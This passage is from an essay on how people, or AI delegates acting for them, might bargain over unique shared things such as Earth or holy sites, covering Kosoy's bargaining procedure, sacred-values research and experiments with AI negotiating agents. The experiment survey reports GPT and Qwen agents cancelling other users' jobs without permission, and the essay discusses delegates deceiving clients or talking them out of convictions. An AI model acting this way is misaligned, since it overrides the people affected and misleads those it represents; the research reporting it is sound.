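where x′ ranges over everything the others could experience. In other words, person i evaluates their own experiences and the unobserved facts as if everyone else's experiences were exactly as i would like.

The procedure has three steps:

1. Everyone bargains using these modified utilities, with everyone's death as the disagreement point.
2. Each person's original utility is worked out for the result of the first bargain, taking an average if that result is a lottery.
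3. These utilities become the disagreement point for a second bargain, in which everyone uses their original preferences.

In Sen's example, the prude's modified utility is 10 without reading the book and 8 with it, whatever the lewd person does. The lewd person imagines that the prude is reading the book, even though there is only one copy, and so gets a modified utility of 15 from reading it and 13 otherwise. The first bargain lets the lewd person read it, which gives both of them their highest modified utility. In their original utilities, the prude gets 7 from this outcome and the lewd person gets 12. In the second bargain, the Nash solution has the prude read the book, which raises these utilities to 8 and 13.

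Kosoy's procedure therefore starts from personal liberty and allows Gibbard's trade. In a similar example from Kosoy, Alice's and Bob's private utopias each contain something its owner hardly values but the other finds very unpleasant. The bargain removes both things. Neither person can do worse in the second bargain than in the first, so Alice can't simply impose her tastes on Bob.

### What this means for a view, a planet and a norm

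Kosoy doesn't apply the operator to landscapes or planets, but it would treat them differently from norms.

| Wish | Part of the formula | First bargain | Second bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| To see an unspoilt valley | xᵢ | Counts | Counts |
| For Earth to survive unseen | y | Counts | Counts |
| For nobody to practise polygamy | x₋ᵢ | Has no effect | Counts as a reason to trade |

In the landscape example, both the view and the energy affect the parties through their own experience, so the operator changes nothing. The first bargain is an ordinary one, where failure to agree leaves everyone with nothing. Its result is already efficient, so the second bargain doesn't change it.

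A wish for Earth to survive unseen does better under Kosoy's procedure than under a narrow reading of Dworkin's, because the operator leaves y alone. Parties that disagree about Earth would still have to bargain over it. A wish can also involve both y and x₋ᵢ. For example, someone may want Earth to survive with people living there much as they do now. The rocks and forests belong in y, but the residents' lives belong in x₋ᵢ, so only part of the wish counts in the first bargain.

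Kosoy would make an exception for people with extreme wishes about y, such as those who would rather see everyone die than accept a future with any suffering in it. For them, a stronger operator would also imagine that y was exactly as they wanted. Another participant in the online discussion pointed out that if the procedure did this for everyone, nobody's wishes would determine y, and that it might exclude the wishes of altruists who worry about terrible suffering. Kosoy was willing to apply it to people who would truly insist on extinction, but doubted there were many. A similar exception for people with inflexible wishes about Earth would remove the influence of those most determined to protect it.

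Norms raise a different difficulty, because disapproval can affect one's own experience. Chang cites an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a prejudiced majority finds it very disagreeable even to know that a minority is present. That distress is part of the majority's own experience, so the operator wouldn't remove it. An AI could prevent it by hiding the minority's presence from the majority, which would be better for the minority than expulsion. But some of the majority might insist on knowing the truth, and their delegates could then present a wish to control others as a wish for peace of mind.

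### Blocs, majorities and copied minds

Kosoy's private utopias came with a rule that nobody could simulate an existing person without their consent. A participant asked why a bargain would produce this rule if a large bloc wanted to simulate one person to punish them, and only the target and a few others objected.

A single bargain might not protect someone whom a bloc wants to punish. Suppose the target has 10 units without the punishment and 1 with it, each member of the bloc has 10 without it and 11 with it, and everyone has 0 if the talks fail. The Nash solution rules out the punishment if the bloc has nine members or fewer, and makes it certain if the bloc has 99 or more. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the punishment a probability of about 0.09, whatever the bloc's size. Kosoy also preferred Kalai-Smorodinsky here, because it is meant to maximize the smallest fraction that anyone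 gets of their best possible gain.

With two bargains, the probability falls to zero. In the first bargain, each member of the bloc imagines that the punishment is already happening and has 11 units regardless, so only the target's own wishes affect what happens to the target. In the second, the target keeps 10 units if there is no deal, so it can refuse any deal that offers less.

The same reasoning applies to Kosoy's example of a majority that is disgusted by gay sex and wants to prevent it everywhere. The first bargain lets gay people live as they choose, so the majority would have to offer them something they valued more to change that. Kosoy would rather accept things far away that seem objectionable than let other people control one's own life. Another participant worried that accommodating people with odd moral views would waste a great deal by everyone else's standards. Kosoy answered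 that the system favors large groups over small ones, and that most people care little about what happens far away. The first point is true of the Nash solution, but much less so of Kalai-Smorodinsky.

A harder objection concerns minds that contain copies of other minds. Suppose Ivan wants to experience every detail of Jane's suffering. To do so, his mind may have to contain a working copy of hers. If the copy's experiences belong to Ivan, the first bargain lets him have what he wants, and Jane enters the second bargain with the torture already in place. If they belong to Jane, her copy gets the life she would choose, and Ivan has to experience that instead. The participant who raised the problem gave the example of someone who wants to feel Hitler suffer but instead experiences Hitler's wildest fantasies coming true.

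Kosoy hoped a more advanced mathematical theory could exclude the running of other people's minds from the scope of anyone's wishes. Almost any experience would then satisfy Ivan's wish, because the operator could interpret it as Jane suffering. The other participant replied that Ivan might ask for strong evidence that it really was Jane. Kosoy was cautiously optimistic but acknowledged that the theory had bigger problems. Until someone solves them, the procedure will be worse at protecting copies of people from cruelty than at protecting people from others' disapproval.

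### Beings with no seat in the bargain

*Sanctuary for Humans* proposes reserving Earth or the solar system for people alive today. One reader of the essay commented that if everyone gets a share of the universe, 0.1% of people can use their shares to create something that 95% strongly want not to exist. The reader's examples were torturing copies of a controversial politician and making violent video games whose AI opponents might be sentient. The copies at least resemble someone who can object, but the AI opponents would be entirely new beings. Another reader replied that some general laws seemed appropriate.

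Kosoy's rule about consent would not protect newly created people. Kosoy accepted that someone could fill a private utopia with low-status people to lord over, and that this could be bad, but still much preferred it to human extinction. Only people alive when the AI starts would take part in the bargain because, Kosoy argues, the AI can reliably identify only them and its builders need only their support. Later beings would depend on those people wanting them to be treated well.

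Those wishes may count for more than they first appear to, because the created beings take no part in the bargain. A literal reading of Kosoy's definitions therefore puts the beings' feelings in y, along with the unseen Earth. The objectors' concern for them would then count from the start, unlike disgust at what other participants experience. One possible compromise is to give someone who only wants to watch a villain suffer a convincing actor who feels nothing. The viewer's own experience would be the same, but this wouldn't satisfy someone who wants the suffering to be real.

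The outcome then depends on the bargaining rule. Suppose each of a thousand parties gets 10 units from a deal and 0 if the talks fail. Creating beings who really suffer would give one party 5 more units and take 1 unit from each of 950 others, while the remaining 49 don't care. The Nash solution rules out the suffering. The version of Kalai-Smorodinsky that maximizes the smallest fraction any party gets of its best possible outcome allows the suffering with a probability of about 0.77. This rule protects the torturer from 950 objectors in the same way that it protected one unpopular person from a large bloc. If the parties could make payments, the 950 could easily buy the torturer out, but this would reward people for having cruel wishes or pretending to have them.

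Neither rule protects the beings for their own sake. If the 950 stopped caring, both rules would allow the torture. Chang makes a related point against the philosopher R. M. Hare, who argued that no actual Nazis wanted to be rid of Jews strongly enough to outweigh the suffering they caused. However weak each persecutor's wish, with enough persecutors per victim their combined wishes would outweigh the suffering. Victims are even worse off if their suffering counts only when it upsets a participant.

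The 95% could protect the beings directly by insisting on a common norm against torture, even inside private shares. The torturer might call this interference, just as the gay couple would if the majority banned their relationship. One way to tell the cases apart is to ignore the objectors' feelings and ask whether anybody still has a complaint. The tortured being does, but nobody does in the couple's case. John Stuart Mill's principle, which Chang quotes, allows society to use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others, and it doesn't require those others to have taken part in dividing up the universe.

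The economist John Harsanyi gives another reason to reject the torturer's claim. He thought calculations of social welfare should exclude sadism, envy and malice, because goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt someone else. Under his original proposal, the objectors' sympathy would still count. Dworkin's proposal would exclude that sympathy along with the torturer's wish for someone else to suffer. The only relevant preference left would be the victim's own, so the outcome would depend on whether the victim counted as a member of the community.

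Protecting the victims is therefore a legitimate norm if they can suffer, for the same reason that a landowner may not torture a guest. But it may be hard to tell whether an opponent in a video game feels anything. Suffering is also an unreliable test for a being designed to enjoy servitude, which might not complain at all. People also disagree about how much suffering is acceptable. Antinatalists, who think it wrong to bring anyone into existence, might want to forbid all new beings. Kosoy's own idea of a good world includes some bad events, because a world without any would be boring, but it excludes true death, permanent damage to someone's mind and eternal torture. A norm could set a minimum standard of this kind and leave the rest to the owner of each share.

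Giving every new being a say in the bargain would be riskier than guaranteeing that none are tortured, because anyone could gain influence by creating a billion beings who shared their wishes. The guarantee doesn't create this incentive, since it gives beings protection but no votes or resources. Enforcing it would still mean inspecting private worlds, including those of people who had never mistreated anyone.

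## Whether a unique thing can be compensated or replaced

Even when parties agree on whose wishes count, they may want different things from the same unique object. One party may want Earth's matter for computers while another wants the planet left alone. Two religions may want different buildings on the same hill. A bargain is easier if the losing side will accept something else, such as a copy of the object, a payment, a turn using it or a chance of winning it. Its willingness to do so depends largely on why it wanted the object.

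### Existence value and permanent loss

Until the 1960s, economists who studied natural resources were mainly interested in how to develop them. John Krutilla helped change this with his article "Conservation Reconsidered" (1967). He distinguished several reasons to value an environment: people may use it, simply enjoy knowing that a unique landscape exists, or want to keep the option of enjoying it later (Resources for the Future, *Conservation Reconsidered Turns 50*). Krutilla counts the preservation of "a grand scenic wonder" as part of many people's "real income" (quoted in Banzhaf 2017).

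Krutilla also suggested that technology might be making the old worry about stocks of raw materials obsolete, in which case the central problem would be providing unspoilt nature. A superintelligent economy would be an extreme case, since it could make almost any material or machine but not another original Earth.

Treating existence value as income gave planners a reason to weigh it alongside timber and electricity. But it also suggests that enough other income could make up for losing a scenic wonder, and some of the people who love it would deny that.

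Krutilla was also concerned that some losses are permanent. Resources for the Future's *In Appreciation* credits him with seeing that irreversible changes to unique resources need a different kind of analysis, because society may not yet appreciate what it has.

Suppose a group can convert a landscape into 20 units of energy, and nobody knows whether the next generation will care about the view. There is a 50% chance that the view will be worth 30 units to them and a 50% chance that it will be worth nothing. Its average value is 15, so converting the landscape now seems better than keeping it forever. But the group could also wait to find out before deciding. If waiting reduces the energy from conversion by 2 units, the group ends up with 30 units half the time and 18 the other half, for an average of 24.

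The result would be different if the group could restore the landscape for free. It would then do best to convert at once, collect the first 2 units of energy, and restore the view if people turned out to want it, for an average of 26. Waiting makes sense because conversion is permanent. An irrevocable contract to convert the landscape next century has the same drawback as converting it today. Even delegates that knew their clients' minds perfectly would have this problem, because they couldn't know what people not yet born would want.

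### Copies, simulations and robot animals

A civilisation that can rebuild planets could offer a copy to whichever side loses the original. The argument for accepting the copy is that only experience matters. A hiker in a perfect simulation of a valley feels the same cold air and sees the same light on the hills as in the real valley, so it is hard to say what the simulation lacks.

Tomasik suggested robot animals and simulated wildlife as a compromise. These would suit deep ecologists who only want the spectacle of nature. The robots could stop suffering when a predator ate them, though Tomasik concedes that they would probably still need to suffer to some degree to function.

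Daniel Dennett took the opposite view. In a remark that Tomasik takes from *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett said he was glad to have real predators in his woods and not "robot beasties". He wanted real predators to live there even though he didn't see them, so more realistic robots would not have helped.

Someone who thinks only experience matters can reply that Dennett's gladness was itself an experience, and that he would have kept it if somebody had secretly replaced the animals. He probably would have, but a secret replacement is not a trade. Dennett would presumably object if his delegate asked him in advance, and a delegate that didn't ask would be deceiving its own client. In Kosoy's formula, a copy can provide the experiences in xᵢ but not the unobserved facts in y.

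An atom-for-atom copy of a relic could lack everything that believers value in it. The anthropologist Richard Sosis observes in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* that holy water, for example, looks and tastes like ordinary water and has the same chemical composition. But people make holy water by performing a ritual, so they can always make more. Religious buildings can be replaceable too. When American Jews moved from the cities to the suburbs, some of their old synagogues became restaurants, department stores and concert venues. Sacred land is different, according to Sosis, because believers usually think that a god or spirit made it holy without human help. If so, no ceremony could transfer its holiness to a copy.

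Sometimes the other side can take the substitute. A party that wants Earth as raw material has no reason to prefer it to another planet of the same composition, so it would lose very little by taking the other planet and leaving Earth to the people who love it. A substitute is of little use only when both sides insist on the original, as they do at some holy places.

### Offering money for something sacred

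Side payments and Krier's prices depend on the assumption that adding money to a deal makes it more attractive, or at least no worse. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested this in the West Bank and Gaza by surveying 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

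Everyone in the experiments opposed the compromises on offer, but some rejected any trade, however much it would benefit their own people. The researchers called the issue a *sacred value* for these participants. By this test, 46% of the settlers treated the Land of Israel as sacred, and 54% of the students treated both Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return as sacred. Among the refugees, at least 80% treated the right of return as sacred.

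Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. A third of them read the basic compromise, a third read the same compromise with a material benefit added, and a third read it with a symbolic concession from the other side. Each group of participants took part in two such experiments. One from each looked like this:

| Participants | Basic compromise | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
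|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

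The material benefit reduced opposition among participants without a sacred value, as an economist would expect. Those with a sacred value became angrier and more supportive of violent resistance, even when the benefit was a life of peace and prosperity instead of cash.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on people with sacred values. They roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust among the students, halved the odds that refugees would report joy at the news of a suicide attack, and reduced intense support for violence among settlers by a factor of four. The concessions didn't make participants more confident that the deal would succeed, so the concessions seem to have mattered for their own sake.

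The researchers also quote leaders who reasoned this way. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, said in 2006 that Israel should apologise for what happened to the Palestinians in 1948, "and then we can talk" about negotiating over the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a retired Israeli general, wanted Hamas to recognise Israel as a Jewish state before making a deal.

These experiments measured reactions to imaginary deals, and people may be quicker to reject a billion dollars in a survey than in a treaty. They may also express outrage to strengthen their side's negotiating position. Among the weaker results, the average effect of symbolic concessions on settlers' support for violence fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, even with a lenient one-tailed test. The main result is still hard to dismiss, because participants who were offered a deal with money reacted worse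 than people with the same convictions who were offered the same deal without it.

The same researchers have reported similar results elsewhere. In a summary reproduced in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), Atran describes material offers backfiring among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. The effect also occurs with values that were not originally religious, such as Iran's right to nuclear capability. A later review, *What Sustains Wars*, repeats the warning about buying off committed opponents but grants that a good deal of cost-benefit reasoning may also be involved.

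Other evidence suggests more room for a deal. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* asked representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians to evaluate the components of possible peace agreements. On average, both groups preferred 55 of the 256 possible deals to the status quo. The most popular deals included practical benefits such as freedom of movement. This doesn't contradict the earlier experiments. An average can hide a minority that would fight any deal, and some of the popular components were symbolic, such as recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people.

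A bargaining rule can take sacred values into account by ranking "lose the shrine and receive money" below "lose the shrine", but then it can't use money to compensate the loser. Tomasik concludes that such bargains need more than one currency, because people are more willing to trade one sacred value for another than for money. Atran, Axelrod and Davis (2007), in *Sacred barriers to conflict resolution*, similarly suggest that a settlement may require concessions that acknowledge the other side's core concerns.

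### Taking turns and drawing lots

Two congregations that only want to pray can use the same building on different days. Taking turns works less well when one party's use destroys the thing, which is one of Nardo's reasons for dividing space instead of time. If people who want to preserve Earth take the first turn, those who value each additional year of its existence still get a lot, but those who want it to survive for good get much less.

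Taking turns may be unacceptable even when it does no harm. Breger (2021) describes religious people who feel that a sacred place loses its sacredness if the other side even sets foot on it.

A lottery avoids the need to share, since the winner gets the thing intact. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, mentions turns and lotteries among the ways states could settle a dispute over something they can't divide. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that both sides should prefer some lottery to a war, because war is a kind of lottery that destroys part of the prize. If a side wins with probability p and fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize's value, war is worth p(1 − d) to that side, while a lottery with the same odds is worth p.

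Suppose A and B both claim a shrine that is worth 1 to whoever gets it. A would win a war 60% of the time, and fighting would destroy a quarter of the shrine's value.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of a war | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Expected value of a lottery with the same odds | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Value of keeping the agreement after losing the lottery | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value of a war after losing the lottery | 0.45 | 0.30 |

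Both sides do better with the lottery until they know the result, but then the loser does better by going to war. Powell compares this to binding arbitration, which saves the expense of a trial only if the loser can't go to court anyway. He therefore thinks the real cause of wars over indivisible things is the inability to make binding promises.

The same inability can cause wars over land that is easy to divide. If A is about to become much stronger, B can't trust A to honour today's terms and may attack while it still has a good chance of winning. In Powell's model, a patient B attacks if the increase in A's chance of winning, multiplied by 1 − d, is greater than d, where d is the fraction of the land's value that war destroys. If war destroys a quarter of the value, an increase of more than about 33 percentage points is enough.

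Unbreakable contracts between AI delegates would solve both problems. Even so, a party might refuse a fair lottery. Powell's argument assumes the two sides agree on the odds of a war, but they may not if each believes God is on its side. Suppose A thinks it has a 90% chance of winning and B thinks it has a 60% chance. A then expects 0.675 from a war and B expects 0.45. No lottery can offer both that much, because their chances of winning it can't add up to more than 1.

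The argument also assumes that people care only about who ends up with the shrine. A believer may think it shameful to stake a shrine on the toss of a coin but honourable to lose it in battle. If agreeing to the lottery costs someone c, whatever the result, they will accept only if

p − c > p(1 − d), or c < pd.

In the example, A would refuse if shame lowered its utility by more than 0.15, and B would refuse if shame lowered its utility by more than 0.10. Ginges and Atran argue that sacred values can lead people to act on their principles when principles and prospects conflict. The 2007 experiments didn't include lotteries, so they don't show how many people would feel this way about one. But people who did would also reject the lotteries that the bargaining rules recommend for the landscape.

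### How places become indivisible

Fearon doubted that many disputes are indivisible by nature. His best candidates were abortion and which prince should sit on the throne of Spain, and he found neither wholly convincing. Disputes between states usually involve several issues, so a state that gives way on one can gain on another or receive a payment. When a dispute becomes effectively indivisible, Fearon looked for the cause in domestic politics and similar mechanisms. For example, a president who would lose office for giving up half a province may refuse a division that would benefit the country.

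The political scientist Ron Hassner argued in 2003 that sacred places are an exception because of what believers think about them. Dumper, in *Managing Contested Holy Sites*, borrows Hassner's term "non-fungible" for holy sites, which, unlike farmland or mineral deposits, can't be exchanged, divided or compensated for. Stacie Goddard, another political scientist, puts more weight on the negotiations, arguing that a territory can come to seem indivisible because of how each side justifies its claim. But Monica Toft points out that something people have made indivisible may be no easier to divide than something that was always indivisible.

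Sosis tries to reconcile these views by separating sacred land from sacred spaces, such as temples and cemeteries. Sacred spaces have clear boundaries and strict rules about entry and behaviour, and they usually cannot be divided. Sacred land is larger and less clearly defined. People have to live on it, with their rubbish and sewage, and what they consider holy is partly an idea. After major festivals Jews say "Next year in Jerusalem" without specifying a part of the city, although it is already divided in many practical ways. Sosis thinks that people can accept dividing the physical land if their idea of it stays whole.

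People can also change their idea of where a sacred place's borders lie. People in the Israeli town of Tzfat told Sosis during fieldwork that holy graves protected Tzfat and nearby Meron from terrorism. In August 2002 a bomber killed nine bus passengers at the Meron junction. When Sosis went back and asked about it, they said the junction lay outside Meron's historical borders. Governments can be flexible too. Successive Israeli governments declared Gaza eternally united with Israel, but Israel handed over its governance in 1993 and removed its remaining settlers in 2005.

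Earth is more like sacred land than a temple. Sosis notes that environmentalists sometimes call land sacred, and people who want to keep Earth "as it is" already live with mines, motorways and a changing climate. They might accept quite large changes if they could still think of the planet as intact, but it's hard to see how they could think of it that way if somebody took it apart.

### The Temple Mount

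The Temple Mount in Jerusalem, which Muslims call the Haram al-Sharif, is a harder case. In the discussion under *Stratified Utopia*, Nardo acknowledged that some people would mourn if the Third Temple were never built there, while others would mourn if al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make way for it. Neither distant galaxies nor a copy of the hill would be a substitute for either building.

Access to holy sites is easier to settle than legal ownership. Unrestricted access was among the most popular components in the study of 256 deals. Segal (2019), in *The Sovereignty Belongs to God Option for the Temple Mount/Haram al-Sharif*, concludes from opinion surveys that neither leadership could politically accept the other side's exclusive sovereignty. He examines avoiding the question by declaring that sovereignty belongs to God. A chapter title in Lehrs (2019), a history of the Jerusalem negotiations,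 quotes a more pessimistic view: "The Temple Mount is the lock and we do not have a key".

An ambiguous treaty can let both sides believe they were right about sovereignty, but it can't put a temple and a mosque on the same spot. Leaving the site alone clearly favours those who want to keep the mosque. But it takes less from those who want a temple than demolition would take from the mosque's supporters, because a temple would still be possible later. The same reason for delay applies to the landscape that a future generation might love. Sosis notes that the Jerusalem of Jewish prayer is an idealised city of the messianic age, so some believers may be able to hope for a temple without demanding a date. Any delay is still a loss for those who want to build one soon.

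Putting off the question has worked before, at least for a time. Hassner (2025), in *War on Sacred Grounds*, counts Jerusalem in 1967 among the compromises that reduced conflict. Israel captured the Old City that year but left a Muslim religious trust in charge of the mosque compound. Neither side had to give up its beliefs about the site, though violence still broke out there later.

Unbreakable contracts could make such a compromise harder to reach. A permanent guarantee would give Muslims the security they want, but it would end the hope that makes waiting bearable for the other side. A guarantee that expired after a thousand years would preserve that hope, but some Muslims might see it as an agreement to demolish the mosque later.

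### What delegates should do with sacred values

A delegate that faithfully represented a sacred value would refuse money and perhaps lotteries. It could still seek other deals, such as an exchange of symbolic concessions. It might also screen out insulting offers if its client had agreed.

But delegates can't make symbolic concessions as easily as they can transfer money, because their clients would have to mean them. In the experiments, the other side itself made the concessions and gave up something it held sacred. If an AI wrote an apology because that was the easiest way to close a deal, and its client wasn't sorry, the apology might be worth nothing to the people who received it.

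Faithful representation would also reward people for calling things sacred. If a bargain protects whatever a party refuses to sell, a delegate has a reason to claim that a car park its client merely likes is sacred. If Goddard's argument is right, this could mislead the client as well as the other side, because a client who keeps hearing a claim defended as an absolute right may come to believe it is one.

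Alternatively, delegates could treat sacred values as ordinary preferences, most crudely by assigning each one an exchange rate with other goods. Nash's theory almost requires this, since it assumes that for any three outcomes a person ranks, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Someone who wouldn't accept even a tiny risk of losing a shrine in exchange for a slightly better dinner violates this assumption. A delegate could assume that its client would accept some such risk and calculate an exchange rate from that, but it might then trade the shrine away and leave the client feeling betrayed.

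A subtler delegate would talk to its client before bargaining. It might point out that the borders of the holy land have moved before, or that a temple need not be built by a set date. Some clients would be glad to hear this, and many disputes would become easier to settle. Ginges and colleagues lend this approach some support because they don't think sacred values are infinitely valuable and note that people can weigh one against another. But a client may also give up a conviction only because the AI argues much better than they do, and if what they concede is permanently lost, they can't recover it by changing their mind back.

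The result also depends on whether both sides' delegates do this. If only one client learns to see a holy hill as ordinary real estate, the other side gets the hill, perhaps for very little. Each party would therefore want stubborn delegates for itself and open-minded ones for its opponents. For example, a party that wanted Earth for its metal could gain a great deal by paying for long philosophical conversations with the people who loved the planet, since these might lead them to value it less.

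## How AI negotiators have handled shared resources in experiments

Krier expects personal AI agents to make bargaining almost free, and most of the proposals need delegates that can reach good agreements and keep them. Researchers have begun to test AI agents on small versions of this problem, such as sharing a budget, a calendar or a food order. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each person their own agent with having a single agent, the coordinator, act for everyone. Separate agents produced worse results for the group in all four settings tested.

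### One agent each or one for everyone

The study covered five models and 77 scenarios in which the agents had to coordinate or make trade-offs. In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. The researchers mentioned deadlines and the consequences of missing them but gave no numbers, so the agents had to work out how much each job mattered. In the second, programmers competed to get their changes into a piece of software before a release. In the third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, so other patients' appointments had to be moved.

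The table gives the results for two Claude models when the separate agents could message one another.

| Setting and measure | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release: value of included changes, compared with the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
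| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

Part of the trouble with the computing budget seems to have been that no agent took charge. As groups grew from 4 agents to 16, the fraction of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. The researchers added a lead agent that had no jobs of its own and told it to rank everyone's jobs by value. Groups of 4 and 8 with a lead agent did better than the coordinator, but groups of 16 did not.

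GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without permission an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. Judging delegates only by the total value they produced would therefore reward them for overriding other people.

The fourth setting most closely resembles a minority with one strong wish. Between 4 and 16 people ordered food or booked a trip together, and one of them had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish or eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents did. The agent that placed the order was nearly always sent the request, but it had the message in view only 47% to 67% of the time. Even with the message in view, it often ignored the request.

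These results lend some support to John's idea of a single bargain solver. But the coordinator received every request directly, from people who had no reason to lie. Better instructions also raised Opus 5's success rate with separate agents in the clinic from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's. The researchers told the agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish booking before ending the call.

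### Paying for a good together

Some shared goods, such as sparing Earth, require total contributions to reach a fixed threshold. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in a game of this kind. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If they contribute less than 120 units in total, there is a probability p that everyone loses whatever they have kept.

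If each player contributes 20, the group reaches the target and each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each can expect to keep

40 × (1 − p),

which is less than 20 only when p is above ½. A group that wants the most money should therefore pay to prevent a likely disaster but not an unlikely one. Human groups in the original experiment reached the target in half their games when p was 0.9, and in none when it was 0.1.

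Four of the five models contributed about 20 units each at every risk above zero, and the fifth, Grok 4.20, contributed about 35. Four of the five also contributed 18 units or more when there was no risk and the money benefited nobody. Telling the models that only their own cash mattered stopped most of this waste. When asked separately, several models correctly identified which strategy paid better at a given risk, but they kept contributing the same amount. Delegates like these would be of little use in the landscape example, where the right decision depends on how much the two parties value the view.

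One unreliable agent could also make a group fail. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target, because nearly every agent contributed exactly its share. When a Qwen3-235B agent replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, mainly because Qwen tended to contribute nothing in the last round. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok agents contributed more than they needed to and could absorb the shortfall. An assurance contract that needs every signer can likewise fail because of one agent.

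Earlier models differed widely in how much they free-rode. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave each of seven agents 20 tokens per round for 15 rounds. The experimenters multiplied contributions to a common pool by 1.6 and divided the result equally. If all seven agents used the same pool, each token contributed returned 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.23 to the agent that gave it. Agents could also choose a pool whose members could punish or reward one another.

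| | Average contribution out of 20 | Chose the pool with punishments and rewards | Contributed 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

People in a similar experiment had contributed 18.3 on average. The last three models in the table are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation. The o3-mini result suggests that it doesn't necessarily lead to free-riding either.

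In both games, every player had the same stake in the shared good. The games therefore test whether a group can get its members to contribute to something they all want, which is easier than protecting a landscape that only two out of ten members care about.

### Using a common resource

Agents can also ruin a shared resource by taking too much of it. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four agents drew on an electricity reserve that replenished itself if they used it moderately. Each had instructions to keep its own power on but no instructions to preserve the reserve. They overused it, even though using less would have served their own longer-term aim.

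Agents that can make their own rules may still reject the ones they need. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents shared a fishery, wrote rules as short computer programs and voted on them. In the harshest version, fishing could not support all five. The agents readily drafted rules that would have saved the group by removing members, but almost always voted those rules down. A small minority might welcome this reluctance to expel anyone, though everybody could lose the fishery as a result. The researchers could also change how willing the agents were to make sacrifices, so the outcome may depend on who writes their instructions.

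Agents can also waste a resource by using too little of it. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) examined groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs, provided they didn't all make the same choice. Gemini groups completed 5.0 jobs on average. Showing all nine agents the same number raised the average only to 5.5, while showing each a different number raised it to 7.25. This is encouraging for schemes in which delegates draw lots to decide who must sign a contract. However, different numbers didn't help Claude Haiku agents, which made the same choice whatever number they saw.

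### When a minority disagrees

*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports one of the few experiments that vary how many parties want something. Eight agents negotiated a single shared value over six rounds. Some had instructions to push it up and the others to push it down, in splits ranging from one against seven to seven against one. When the sides were very unequal, agents on the smaller side were more likely to abandon their assigned position, though agents on the larger side sometimes did so too. For the two parties who love the landscape, a delegate that gave in to the other eight could be worse than none, since it might consent to conversion on their behalf.

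Discussion can also make models more willing to sacrifice individuals. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) gave models moral dilemmas about directly harming someone to benefit a larger number of people. All the models judged such harm more acceptable after group discussion than when answering alone, although GPT-4.1's answers changed significantly only in groups of three. The dilemmas were hypothetical, but a minority might reasonably worry about letting a group of such models decide what happens to it.

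In other tests, the agents share a single thing and can't all have their way with it. For Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave three copies of the same Claude model four hours to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. Paliskara and colleagues cite this work as evidence that conflict between agents with incompatible goals can readily escalate into "a turf war".

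Agents with opposed instructions can still reach agreement. In *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), one agent was told to favor a perfectly orderly plan and the other a plan with some chaos, and they agreed 82.5% of the time. This was the hardest pairing for them, but the researchers acknowledge that such invented characters are less opposed than real stakeholders can be. An agent told to like chaos may accept a little less of it, while someone who thinks a valley is sacred may be unwilling to give up any part of it.

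*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) uses a negotiation that more closely resembles the landscape example. Six parties must settle five issues about a new sports facility, and two of them have a veto. The experiments compare ways for agents to infer what others want. Researchers could use the same setup to test how a minority fares with and without a veto.

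### Choosing a delegate

If parties can pick their own delegates, the best choice for each may be bad for the group. Huynh and colleagues simulated agents that copied whichever models earned more. In a population of six, this favored the model that contributed least. At a 90% risk of disaster, groups selected this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models chosen at random. In larger populations, selection favored a model that contributed its fair share when the risk was moderate or high.

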